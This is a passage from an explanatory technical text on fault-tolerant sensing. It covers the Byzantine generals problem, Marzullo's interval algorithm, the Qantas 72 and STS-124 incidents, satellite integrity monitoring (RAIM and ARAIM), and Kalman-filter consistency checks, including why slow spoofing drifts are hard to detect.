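In a real system, the commander might be a sensor and the lieutenants the computers that use its readings. Even if all the computers are connected to the same wire, a faulty sensor can produce a voltage between a 0 and a 1, which some computers will read as 0 and others as 1.

#### Why three generals cannot cope with one traitor

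We assume that the messages are unsigned, so a traitor can send anything. We also assume that every message sent arrives, and that the receiver knows who sent it and notices if an expected message is missing.

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1, "The commander told me to retreat." Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because a loyal commander gave that order.

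Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports the retreat order to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he has to attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat, because he heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from the other lieutenant. The two loyal lieutenants now do opposite things, which breaks the first requirement. No procedure can prevent this, because Lieutenant 1 can't tell the two situations apart.

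With unsigned messages, agreement despite f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 participants. This follows from the three-general case, in which agreement is impossible if one general is a traitor. If some procedure let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could use it by each simulating f of them. One traitor among the three would control at most f simulated generals, so the procedure would still work. Since three generals cannot cope with one traitor, no such procedure can exist.

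#### Why four are enough

With one commander and three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two, then obeys the majority of the three orders received, one from the commander and one from each of the other lieutenants.

If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, each loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant. Whatever the traitor reports, "attack" wins by at least two to one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on their orders accurately. For example, if the commander sends "attack", "attack" and "retreat", each lieutenant ends up with the same three orders, so they all attack.

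With more than one traitor, the generals must also pass on reports about reports, and handling f traitors takes f + 1 rounds. In the basic procedure, the last round takes 6 messages for one traitor among four generals, 120 for two among seven, and 3,024 for three among ten. Rough agreement requires just as many generals as exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues prove that agreeing on a time of attack to within ten minutes also takes 3f + 1.

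#### What signatures change

Unforgeable signatures prevent a traitor from faking another general's orders. With three generals, a treacherous Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat, because it would lack the commander's signature. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants show them to each other, see that the commander is a traitor, and both follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating. The procedure works with any number of traitors, f, although it still takes f + 1 rounds.

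A simple signature, such as the message multiplied by a secret number, is enough to protect against accidental faults, but protecting against an intelligent attacker requires cryptography. In either case, the signature shows only who sent a value, so a broken sensor can still sign a wrong one.

The agreed value can still be wrong. In the example of the treacherous commander, the lieutenants all agreed on a traitor's order. Lamport and colleagues therefore also recommend separate input devices, such as redundant radars alongside the redundant computers in a missile defence system.

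### How a cracked diode split four healthy computers

On 13 May 2008, engineers were loading propellant into the space shuttle Discovery for its next mission, STS-124. Four onboard computers were comparing results from what should have been the same data. According to *STS-124* (Bergin, 2008), computer 4 received data that did not match the others', and the system voted it out. Three seconds later, the same happened to computer 2. Engineers switched off both computers. When they read the status of a suspect data unit, computer 3 also disagreed with computer 1, leaving no two computers in agreement.

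All four computers were working properly. The fault was a cracked diode in the data unit, which passed information between the shuttle's equipment and the computers. NASA explains that the crack turned the diode into a capacitor, which shortened some of the electrical pulses on the line. Whether a computer could still read a shortened pulse depended on the sensitivity of its receiver, which varied with manufacture, temperature and supply voltage. Computer 4 apparently had the least sensitive receiver. As the crack widened, the pulses became too short for the other computers to read as well.

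Four computers are enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault. The shuttle's software had special handling for errors that only some of the computers received, but its designers had not allowed for a fault that behaved like this. The software removed the computers that had received bad data, but not the unit that had sent it. The launch was planned for 31 May, and engineers replaced the unit overnight, before they knew why it had failed.

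Something similar had happened in a shuttle programme laboratory about 25 years before NASA wrote its account. A technician had fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data line, and the reflected signals split the four computers two against two, so there was no majority.

Timing can cause the same kind of split. Researchers bombarded a chip for TTP/C, a data network for cars and aircraft, with heavy ions to see how it would fail. In some runs, the chip began sending messages slightly early. Receivers with fast clocks accepted them while those with slow clocks rejected them, and the two groups stopped communicating. The network's rules made chips in the minority shut down, but sometimes the faulty chip was in the majority and kept splitting the remaining chips until the whole system failed. Later versions of the chip have more protection against such errors.

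A 2003 paper by Driscoll and colleagues recounts a series of incidents involving Byzantine faults that almost grounded a major type of airliner, according to a synopsis by RVS, a research group at Bielefeld University. The synopsis also says engineers were slow to take these faults seriously, perhaps partly because the faults can look too contrived to worry about and the full solution is expensive.

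### Marzullo's interval algorithm

If a sensor's accuracy is known, its reading can be treated as a range that should contain the true value, instead of the single number used so far. For example, if a thermometer accurate to within half a degree reads 20, the true temperature should be between 19.5 and 20.5. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, uses these ranges to determine which values are still possible when up to f of n sensors are wrong.

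The reasoning is short. At least n − f sensors are correct, and all their intervals contain the true value. So any value that lies in fewer than n − f intervals cannot be the true one. The algorithm finds the smallest and the largest values that lie in at least n − f intervals, and its output is the range between them:

1. List the two ends of every interval and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Start a counter at zero and go up the list. Add 1 where an interval begins and subtract 1 after an interval ends.
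3. The output begins where the counter first reaches n − f.
4. The output ends at the last point where the counter is still at least n − f.

Ao and colleagues give an example with five sensors, of which sensor 5 is faulty:

| Sensor | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0 to 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 to 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 (faulty) | 1.4 to 4.6 | 3.2 |

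With n = 5 and f = 1, the algorithm looks for values that lie in at least four intervals:

| Value | What happens there | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensor 2 begins | 1 |
| 0.8 | Sensor 4 begins | 2 |
| 1.4 | Sensor 5 begins | 3 |
| 1.5 | Sensor 3 begins | 4 |
| 2.7 | Sensor 1 begins | 5 |
| 2.8 | Sensor 4 ends | 4 |
| 3.2 | Sensor 2 ends | 3 |

The counter reaches four at 1.5 and drops below four after 3.2, so the output is 1.5 to 3.2, which is narrower than any of the five intervals. A later refinement, the Brooks-Iyengar algorithm, also gives a single best estimate, here about 2.63. It averages the midpoints of the overlapping stretches, giving more weight to those that more sensors support.

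#### Which bad sensors it can identify

An interval that does not touch the output cannot contain the true value, so its sensor must be wrong. In the example, sensor 5's interval overlaps the output, so this check does not detect the fault.

If sensor 5 instead reports 5.0 to 6.0, the only values in at least four intervals are those from 2.7 to 2.8, where the four good sensors overlap. The output shrinks to that range, and sensor 5 is detectably wrong. The earlier, more plausible error was more harmful because it made the output 17 times as wide and went undetected, although the output still contained the true value.

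The algorithm can also establish that a sensor is wrong without showing which one. For example, three sensors, at most one of them wrong, might report the intervals 0 to 2, 1 to 6, and 5 to 7. The first and third intervals do not overlap, so one of those two sensors must be wrong. The values from 1 to 2 and from 5 to 6 each lie in two intervals, so the algorithm returns the range from 1 to 6. All three intervals overlap this range, so it does not show which sensor is wrong. Because the algorithm always returns one unbroken range, the output also includes the values between 2 and 5, which are impossible, since they lie in only one interval.

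#### When the output stays narrow

A range that contains the true value is of little use if it is too wide. Marzullo proves that when fewer than half the sensors are faulty, the output range is no wider than at least n − 2f of the original intervals. In the example with five sensors, that means at least three of them.

If the system knows the maximum width a sensor's interval should have, it can discard any interval that is wider. Every remaining interval then has an acceptable width, and so does the output, as long as fewer than half the sensors are faulty. Three sensors can therefore tolerate one faulty sensor.

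If the system cannot recognise an overwide interval, those n − 2f wide intervals might all come from faulty sensors. At least one is certain to come from a correct sensor only if n − 2f is greater than f, which means that fewer than a third of the sensors may be faulty. Tolerating one faulty sensor therefore takes four sensors in total. With only three, two correct sensors might report 2 to 3 and 2.5 to 4 while a faulty one reports 0 to 10. The output is then 2 to 4, wider than either correct interval.

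Marzullo shows that if half or more of the sensors may be faulty, the faulty ones can make the output as wide as an attacker wants. But if every failed sensor can be recognised as failed, one working sensor out of n is enough.

Software that receives a range also needs a rule for using it. Marzullo gives the example of a relief valve that should open when the pressure in a vessel exceeds a limit. If the limit falls inside the range, the pressure may or may not be too high. To prevent an explosion, the valve should open if any value in the range exceeds the limit, even though it will sometimes open unnecessarily. For a catalyst that is dangerous at low pressure, the system should follow the opposite rule and inject it only if every value in the range is high enough.

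### Agreement or accuracy?

When several computers each combine the sensor data, how closely their results agree and how accurate those results are can both matter. Improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

Ao and colleagues describe a 1980s method by Dolev and colleagues for bringing computers into close agreement. Each computer discards the f highest and f lowest values it has received, averages a selection of the rest, and sends out the result for another round. As long as fewer than a third of the participants are faulty, each round at least halves the largest possible disagreement, so ten rounds reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original size. But repeating the exchange adds no new measurements, so the computers may agree very closely on an inaccurate value.

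*Proximal Byzantine Agreement* (Shadmon and Arden, 2025) presents a method that prioritizes accuracy in control systems that rely on noisy sensors. The method handles readings with several components, such as position and speed. For every sufficiently large subset of the values received, it finds the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the values in that subset. It then scores how well each subset fits its median and uses the median of the best-fitting subset. It also gives a radius around the result that measures how far faulty values could have shifted it.

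The computers exchange no further messages, so their results may differ slightly. This doesn't matter in the many industrial systems where a single controller uses the result.

Shadmon and Arden's method needs 4f + 1 data sources to tolerate f faulty ones, however many components each reading has. Older methods need more sources as the number of components grows. With ten components and one faulty source, Shadmon and Arden's method needs 5 sources, Byzantine vector consensus needs 13, and the Brooks-Iyengar algorithm needs 21.

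In simulations with one attacker and symmetrical noise, the new method with 5 sources was about as accurate as vector consensus with 13. When large errors were more common in one direction, it was more accurate than the older methods given the same small number of sources. On a cheap single-board computer, it ran up to 124 times faster than vector consensus. The results are promising but come from artificial data rather than a working control system.

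Shadmon and Arden also point out that the interval methods assume every working sensor's range contains the true value. A sensor with slightly optimistic error limits violates that assumption without being obviously broken, and the guarantees then no longer hold. Their own method doesn't use stated ranges. Its radius is certain to contain the median of the good readings, but that median differs from the true value if the good readings all err in the same direction.

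### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched down. The pilot pulled back on the control stick, but the aircraft did not respond for almost two seconds. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again, less violently.

According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured and another 39 received hospital treatment.

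One of three units that supplied flight data had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, probably because it attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The other two units worked normally throughout the flight. A system with three sources should have coped with this, but it failed to because of an attempt to fix a different problem with voting.

#### Why the aircraft did not use the middle value

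The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the A330's computers automatically lower the nose when the angle seems dangerously high.

For most flight data, the computers used the middle of the three values. They handled the angle of attack differently because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, the two on the right could be wrong together and outvote the correct one on the left. The computers rejected sensor 1 in this way during a test flight of the related A340 in December 1991.

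Airbus then designed a new algorithm. In simplified form, it worked like this:

1. Compare each of the three values with the middle one, 25 times a second.
2. If they are consistent, use the average of values 1 and 2, and limit how fast this average may change.
3. If value 1 or 2 is too far from the middle value, ignore both and keep using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. If any value stays too far away for more than one second, reject its source for the rest of the flight.
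5. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, take the current average of values 1 and 2 without comparing them or limiting the change, then go back to normal. If step 4 has rejected one of them, use value 3 in its place.

Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could use an old value while manoeuvring, so step 5 forced the computers to take a new one.

The algorithm handled a sensor that jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, because step 4 rejected that sensor before step 5. It also handled a gradual drift and a single spike. But if one spike ended within a second and another was present 1.2 seconds after the first began, the computers accepted the second as genuine.

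This happened over the Indian Ocean, where the aircraft's true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees and the spikes reached 50.6. The computers ignored the first spike and held 2.3 degrees for 1.2 seconds. They then averaged 2.3 with the 50.6 from a second spike, got about 26 degrees, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. Airbus's simulations reproduced the recorded movement if the second spike lasted another 0.4 seconds. The limit on how fast the average could change, meant to keep out sudden errors, then slowed its return to the correct value.

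A plain mid-value selector would have ignored these spikes, since two good values of about 2.3 degrees were available throughout. It would still have had the original problem with the two sensors on the right.

#### What the backups shared

The A330 had three primary flight computers, each with two channels that checked each other. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, but both worked from the same flawed specification. After the first dive, other computers took over from the one in charge. They ran the same algorithm on the same data, and the aircraft dived again.

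The ATSB knew of no other case in which this flaw had caused a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. Those hours were flown between 1992 and 2009, a small part of them after the accident. That record met the certification standard for a failure of this severity. It also shows that a long safe history is little evidence of how a system will handle an unusual combination of inputs. Investigators know of only three times this type of data unit produced such spikes in more than 128 million hours of operation.

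Airbus's safety assessment had identified this kind of dive as a hazard, but the only way it found for bad data to cause one was two units giving wrong values at the same time. Engineers had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them.

Within about a week of the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off any data unit that showed the same fault. It later redesigned the algorithm. The new version still averages values 1 and 2, but no longer holds an old value for 1.2 seconds (ATSB, 2011). It adds checks on whether the three values are consistent, and it monitors each one for repeated swings. A source that fails this test is excluded for the rest of the flight. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009.

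In 1990, Marzullo discussed the related problem of sensors that give a wrong value, recover and then go wrong again. Because of this, the limit of f has to cover every sensor that fails at any time while the system collects its readings.

### When one cause affects several sensors

Every method in this section assumes that at most f sources fail. The algorithms cannot check this assumption, and their guarantees do not hold if it is false. Engineers usually defend it by arguing that the sources fail independently, so several failures at once are extremely unlikely.

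If three sensors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures are independent, at least two sensors will fail on about 3 flights in a million. A common cause, such as ice, that disables two sensors together on 1 flight in 10,000 would by itself affect 100 flights in a million. Making each sensor ten times more reliable would then hardly reduce the total, because almost all of the risk comes from the common cause.

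On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 became stuck as it climbed near Pamplona, Spain. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, they indicated 4.5 degrees, just above the 4.2 degrees at which the stall protection became active at that speed. The third sensor was working, but the flight computer disregarded it because the other two agreed, and the stall protection lowered the nose. BFU (2015), the German accident investigator, reports that the aircraft descended about 4,000 feet in roughly a minute before the crew stopped the descent. Nobody was hurt. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a safety directive from the European aviation regulator, also attributes the event to two blocked sensors.

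The vote worked exactly as designed. Two matching values beat one that differed, and the one that differed was right.

Maintenance can also cause several sensors to fail together. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan, France, killing seven people. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered two of its angle-of-attack sensors during a rinse three days earlier. The water froze at high altitude, and both sensors stopped moving.

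Redundant computers can fail together if they share a power supply, as happened on the International Space Station in June 2007. IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* quotes an internal NASA report that all three channels of the central and terminal computers on the Russian side lost secondary power. The station could no longer control its Russian systems. No voting rule could have helped, because none of the three channels was still working.

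Spoofing is a deliberate common cause of failure. Three satellite receivers on the same airliner pick up the same counterfeit signals, so they will report the same false position. If the navigation computer gives each source one vote, the receivers will outvote a correct inertial system, and adding a fourth receiver only makes their majority larger.

Voting can also discard a genuine anomaly. If only one radar is positioned to see a real missile, its report looks like a sensor fault, and a majority vote will reject it.

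A source that does not share the other sensors' weaknesses gives better protection, and it need not be a sensor. Marzullo describes a program that controlled a train and received the train's position from sensors along the track. The program could also calculate where the train should be from its starting point and the commands it had been sent. A track sensor that contradicted this calculation was probably faulty, even if neighbouring sensors agreed with it. But the calculation would be wrong if the train did not respond to commands as expected.

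## How do navigation systems test whether measurements agree?

Marzullo's train program could check a track sensor because it had another way to work out where the train was. A satellite navigation receiver usually picks up more satellites than it needs, so it can compute its position from many different groups of them. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses the spare measurements to detect a faulty satellite. It is a form of integrity monitoring, which means continuously testing whether users can trust a system's output to within a stated error bound, and warning them in time when they cannot.

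Voting compares several readings of the same quantity. A receiver measures its distance from each of several satellites, and these distances differ, so it tests whether they agree by checking whether any single position would produce them all.

### The residual of the best fit

A receiver solves for four unknowns, as Inside GNSS's *GPS EASY Suite II* sets out: three coordinates and the error of its own clock. It starts from a rough position, calculates the distance it should measure to each satellite from there, and subtracts these from the distances it did measure. The differences, y, depend on the correction it needs to make, x:

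y = Hx + v + f

Here v is ordinary noise and f is any fault. Each row of H describes how one distance would change if the receiver moved a metre east, north or up, or if its clock error changed by the equivalent of a metre. In *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, Joerger and Pervan (2016) scale the measurements so that the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1.

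The receiver chooses the correction that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. This least-squares solution is

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy,

and the residuals are

r = y − Hx̂ = My, where M = I − H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ.

Multiplying M by H gives H − H = 0, so the term Hx disappears and r = M(v + f). The residuals depend only on noise and faults, so the receiver can test them without knowing its true position.

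The test adds up the squares of the residuals to get q. If there is no fault, q follows a chi-square distribution with n − m degrees of freedom, where n is the number of measurements and m the number of unknowns. This is the distribution of the sum of the squares of n − m independent, normally distributed errors. The designer chooses how often the test may reject good measurements and looks up the limit that q will exceed that often when there is no fault.

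With four satellites and four unknowns, some position always fits the measurements exactly, however wrong one of them is, so the residuals are zero and the receiver cannot detect the fault. With five, a large enough fault in one satellite leaves no position that fits all the measurements, so the receiver can detect it. But dropping any one of the five leaves four that fit perfectly, so the receiver cannot tell which one is faulty. With six, it can drop each satellite in turn, and the remaining five agree only when the faulty one is dropped. The receiver therefore needs five satellites to detect one fault and six to exclude it, provided that they are well spread across the sky.

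### An example with three altimeters

Joerger and Pervan use a smaller problem with one unknown and three measurements of it, so that H is a column of three 1s. Suppose that three altimeters, each with a standard deviation of 10 metres, read 1,004, 996 and 1,060 metres. The least-squares estimate is their average, 1,020 metres, and the residuals are −16, −24 and +40 metres. Divided by 10 and squared, they add up to

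q = 2.56 + 5.76 + 16 = 24.3.

There are 3 − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom. If the test may reject good readings one time in 1,000, the limit is 13.8, so it detects a fault. It then drops each altimeter in turn and tests the other two, which leaves one degree of freedom and a limit of 10.8:

| Altimeters used | Estimate | q | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1,020 m | 24.3 | 13.8 | Fail |
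| 2 and 3 | 1,028 m | 20.5 | 10.8 | Fail |
| 1 and 3 | 1,032 m | 15.7 | 10.8 | Fail |
| 1 and 2 | 1,000 m | 0.3 | 10.8 | Pass |

Only altimeters 1 and 2 agree, so the system excludes altimeter 3 and uses 1,000 metres.

Exclusion can also remove the wrong instrument. Suppose the true height is 1,000 metres and altimeter 3 reads 1,040 because of a fault, while ordinary noise makes altimeters 1 and 2 read 1,025 and 985. The three readings fail the test with q = 16.2. Dropping altimeter 3 lowers q to 8.0, which passes, but dropping altimeter 2 lowers it to 1.1. A system that chose the lowest q would therefore discard a good altimeter and keep the faulty one, and the error in its height estimate would grow from 17 metres to 32.5.

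Joerger and Pervan treat excluding a suspect satellite as a trade-off, because it lets an aircraft continue an approach that it would otherwise have to abandon but adds the risk of excluding the wrong satellite. The trade-off matters more as the number of satellites grows. A receiver in Chicago might pick up five to ten satellites from any one navigation system and 25 to 35 from all four global systems together. The extra measurements make the tests more powerful, but using more satellites also makes it more likely that one of them is faulty.

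### How wrong could an undetected fault make the answer?

Measurements can pass the test despite a fault. If altimeter 3 were 30 metres too high, the average would be 10 metres too high and q would usually stay below 13.8. Pilots need to know how large an undetected error could be.

The protection level is an error bound that must hold, except with a stated, very small probability, even if the receiver has missed a fault. It therefore covers the error that a fault could cause without raising the fault flag, which indicates only whether the current measurements disagree.

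One way to calculate it is solution separation, which compares the estimate from all the sources with estimates that leave some of them out. In the altimeter example, the estimate from altimeters 1 and 2 has a standard deviation of 7.1 metres. The difference between that estimate and the full one has a standard deviation of 4.1 metres when all three altimeters are working. Leaving out each altimeter in turn gives three such differences, and a limit of 14.6 metres on each keeps the overall rate of false rejections to about one in 1,000.

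If altimeter 3 is faulty but all the differences are within the limit, the full estimate is at most 14.6 metres from the estimate that uses only altimeters 1 and 2. The fault cannot affect the two-altimeter estimate, so the error of the full estimate is at most 14.6 metres plus the error of the two-altimeter estimate.

The remaining step is to decide how large the random errors in altimeters 1 and 2 might be. If each altimeter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty, some altimeter is faulty about 3 times in 100,000. If the bound is allowed to fail once in 10 million times overall, it can be allowed to fail one time in 300 when there is a fault. A bell-curve error exceeds 2.94 standard deviations, here 20.8 metres, about one time in 300. The protection level is therefore 14.6 + 20.8 = 35.4 metres. Double faults, and errors this large without any fault, are too unlikely to change the result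 much.

The same reasoning gives the general equation that Berz (2026), in *Advanced RAIM*, a presentation by the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, shows in a compact form. In words, it is

allowed risk = sum over all faults of (chance of the fault) × (chance that the estimate without the faulty sources errs by more than the protection level minus the test limit).

None of these numbers depends on the altimeters' readings, so the protection level would be 35.4 metres even if all three read exactly 1,000. The largest error an operation can tolerate is called its alert limit. If that limit is 30 metres, these altimeters are unsuitable, however well they agree. The protection level also depends on how many false rejections the operator will accept. Allowing only one in a million would widen the test limit to 20.8 metres and raise the protection level to about 42 metres.

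Because the calculation needs only the satellites' positions and the assumed error and fault rates, operators can make it before a flight. Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* (2026), from a manual for its cockpit equipment, gives these limits for RAIM:

| Phase of flight | Limit |
|---|---|
| Oceanic and en route | 2.0 nautical miles (3.7 km) |
| Terminal area, near an airport | 1.0 nautical mile (1.9 km) |
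| Non-precision approach | 0.3 nautical miles (560 m) |

If RAIM is unavailable when the aircraft reaches the start of the final approach, the pilot must abandon the approach. Even if the displayed position is correct, the receiver can no longer check it.

### Advanced RAIM

Those limits are wide because RAIM supports only sideways guidance. An aircraft descending through cloud also needs a reliable height, and the errors must be much smaller. The *ARAIM milestone 2 report* notes that adding vertical guidance raises the official severity of an undetected error from "major" to "hazardous".

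Advanced RAIM (ARAIM) is designed to use several satellite constellations and two radio frequencies. Using two frequencies lets the receiver remove most of the delay caused by the upper atmosphere. The original RAIM relied on fixed assumptions about GPS accuracy and failure rates. These may not suit a newer constellation, which may have more faults until it matures, and Berz says that combining new constellations with the old RAIM is incorrect. For ARAIM, ground organisations analyse each constellation's performance and send updated error and fault rates to aircraft through the satellites' signals.

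ARAIM also tests for faults that affect several satellites at once. Berz distinguishes narrow faults, such as a clock failure or an unannounced manoeuvre by one satellite, from wide faults, such as a mistake by a constellation's ground control that corrupts many satellites.

She, Misovec and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the Reference Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, describe how the receiver handles them:

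1. It lists possible faults, with their probabilities, until those left off the list are too unlikely to matter.
2. It computes one position from all the satellites, and another for each listed fault from only the satellites which that fault would not affect.
3. It compares each of these positions with the full one. If every difference is within its limit, it calculates the protection levels.
4. If a difference is too large, it tries excluding each satellite, and each constellation with a fault on the list, and repeats the tests on the rest.
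5. If no exclusion makes the measurements consistent, it gives a separate estimate of how uncertain the position is.

Simulations by She and colleagues show why a receiver has to test for more than single-satellite faults. They assumed that a GPS satellite is faulty with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a Galileo satellite with a probability of 3 in 100,000. With ten satellites in view from each system and independent faults, the chance that two are faulty together is about 7.5 in 100 million, compared with a total risk budget of 10 in 100 million. They also assumed a probability of 2 in 10,000 for a fault across all of Galileo. That is 2,000 times the budget, so the receiver has to check Galileo against a position from GPS alone.

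Six groups in Europe and the United States wrote their own versions of this algorithm and compared the results. Of the 15 pairs of programs, 14 showed "good" agreement and one "fair". In the published comparison, the largest difference between any two horizontal protection levels was 0.56 metres. This is good evidence that the groups coded the algorithm correctly. It is little evidence that the assumed fault rates are right, because all six programs used the same ones. The A330's two software teams had a similar problem when they worked from one flawed specification.

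Blanch (2012) recommends adding a chi-square test of the residuals to the position comparisons, which test for particular faults. The chi-square test can detect disagreement that does not match any of those faults.

In September 2026, Berz estimated start dates of about 2026 for horizontal service and about 2030 for vertical service. Standards bodies and manufacturers were still developing the receivers. With GPS and one other constellation on two frequencies, Berz expects worldwide coverage for approaches with vertical guidance down to about 200 feet above the runway.

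### Checks over time

RAIM tests each set of measurements by itself. A vehicle with motion sensors can also compare a new reading with a prediction based on previous ones, usually with a Kalman filter.

The filter keeps an estimate of quantities such as position and speed, and of how uncertain each one is. Between position readings, it uses measured accelerations and rotations to predict where the vehicle should be. When a reading arrives, the filter calculates the residual, r, which is the reading minus the prediction. It then compares this with the variance that the residual should have:

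S = P + R,

where P is the variance of the prediction and R that of the sensor. (If the filter does not estimate the measured quantity directly, P becomes HPHᵀ.)

PX4, a widely used autopilot program for drones, applies such a check to every sensor reading that its filter uses as an observation. It expresses the result as a test ratio and rejects the reading if the ratio is above 1. PX4's *Vision Target Estimator Deep Dive*, which covers an experimental filter for landing on a target, defines it as

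test ratio = (r²/S) / 3.84.

A residual reaches the limit when it is 1.96 times its expected standard deviation, which happens to 5% of correct readings.

Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres and the sensor has one of 0.3 metres. Then S = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so residuals should have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A reading 0.8 metres from the prediction has a test ratio of 0.67 and passes, while one 1.2 metres away has a ratio of 1.5 and fails.

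After accepting a reading, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it. The fraction is P/(P + R), here 0.64, so the reading that was 0.8 metres away moves the estimate by 0.51 metres. If that reading was false, most of its error is now in the estimate and will affect the next prediction.

The main PX4 filter lets users set each sensor's limit as a number of standard deviations. In an older version of PX4, the default for height was five. At ten readings a second, a 5% limit would reject a good reading every two seconds on average, while a limit of five standard deviations would reject one about every two days of flying. But in the example above, the wider limit would also accept false readings up to 2.5 metres from the prediction.

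#### When rejection goes on too long

A filter cannot reject a sensor indefinitely, because its prediction gets worse without new readings. The rejected sensor may also have been correct. PX4's documentation gives the example of a drone climbing a slope at a constant height above the ground. The drone's downward-facing range finder correctly shows a constant distance, but the accelerometers show a climb, so the filter may reject the range finder.

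If the range finder is the drone's only active source of height, PX4 waits for five seconds of inconsistent data and then resets its height to match the sensor. If the sensor is faulty, the reset puts a false value into the height estimate. The A330's rule of accepting a new value after 1.2 seconds is similar and carries the same danger.

PX4 has two modes for handling satellite positions. The default mode assumes that satellite navigation is generally reliable. If the satellite position disagrees with the navigation filter's estimate for a long time and the drone has no other source of position, this mode resets the estimate to the satellite position. If an operator switches on faulty satellite data in flight, the estimate may jump to a false position, which the documentation calls "potentially dangerous". The dead-reckoning mode avoids such resets while the drone has another source of position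 or speed. Neither mode can automatically detect false satellite data at startup, because the filter has no earlier estimate to compare the data with.

### What the tests take for granted

Chi-square tests and Kalman-filter checks usually assume that noise follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation. If the designer assumed 10 metres for the three altimeters but the true figure was 20, the test would reject good readings about 18% of the time instead of 0.1%. If the designer assumed 20 metres but the true figure was 10, the faulty reading of 1,060 metres would pass, because q would fall from 24.3 to 6.1.

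PX4's documentation warns of both mistakes, and the software sets a minimum noise level for its landing sensors in case a sensor's reported accuracy is too high. When the filter keeps rejecting readings, the documentation advises users to check the noise settings before changing the limit. ARAIM is more cautious. It uses a bell curve wide enough to cover the real errors and adds an allowance for constant biases.

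The tests also depend on how many faults can occur together. If two altimeters had the same error, the system would exclude the correct one, much as happened with the two stuck sensors on the Lufthansa A321. Assuming the wrong fault rate is just as serious, because it makes the protection level unreliable. If the altimeters fail ten times as often as the designer assumed, an error beyond 35.4 metres becomes about ten times as likely, and the readings may give no sign of this.

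These tests depend most on the measurements being independent. If all three altimeters read 60 metres too high, their residuals do not change. The same happens in the satellite equations with any fault that shifts the measured distances exactly as a change of position would, because M multiplied by H is zero.

ARAIM allows for some faults with a common cause by including those that affect a whole satellite constellation. But the list of threats behind its design, which Berz reproduces from a 2012 report, does not include spoofing, and a spoofer can choose false distances that agree with each other.

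### Why a slow drift is harder to catch than a jump

A Kalman filter compares each reading with an estimate that earlier readings have influenced. If an error grows slowly, the filter absorbs a little of it each time, and its next prediction is wrong in the same direction.

Suppose the drone from the earlier example stays still, with the same uncertainties at every reading. If its satellite position suddenly jumps by 10 metres, the test ratio is about 104 and the filter rejects the reading. If the false position instead moves by only 0.1 metres per reading, the filter's estimate follows slightly behind, and the residual settles at 0.1/0.64 = 0.16 metres, ignoring noise. The test ratio from the drift alone is about 0.025. After 100 readings, or ten seconds, the estimate is almost 10 metres wrong and the check has not detected the error.

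*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) describes a PX4 simulation in which the test ratio also stayed below 1 while a gradual false drift moved the estimated position away from the true one.

RAIM is less vulnerable to this problem because it checks each set of measurements without relying on earlier ones. A slow drift in one satellite's clock produces a larger residual as it grows, and the receiver will detect the drift once it is large enough. Until then, the protection level is supposed to cover the resulting error.

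Averaging many of a Kalman filter's residuals can reveal a drift, because noise tends to average out while a drift keeps pushing the residuals in the same direction. In the drone example, the average residual would be three standard deviations from zero after about 92 readings, when the position was about 9 metres wrong. PX4 records a smoothed test ratio that keeps its sign, which could reveal such a pattern. But a badly tuned filter also produces residuals that lean in one direction, so a long average is sensitive to small model errors as well as to false data.

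Navigation systems can also test how fast the disagreement is growing. *Improved integrity algorithms for integrated GPS/INS systems* reports simulated flights in which aircraft combined GPS with inertial sensors. Existing methods took a long time to detect slowly growing errors. Testing the growth rate detected the worst of these errors in 40% less time, assuming only one failure at a time.

Better motion sensors help too, because the filter can then rely more on its own prediction. GPS World's *GNSS Spoofing Detection* describes tests on a ground vehicle in which false positions drifted by 0.5 to 2 metres over ten seconds. With an industrial-grade inertial sensor, the system detected all three versions of the attack within a second. With a consumer-grade sensor, it took up to two seconds.

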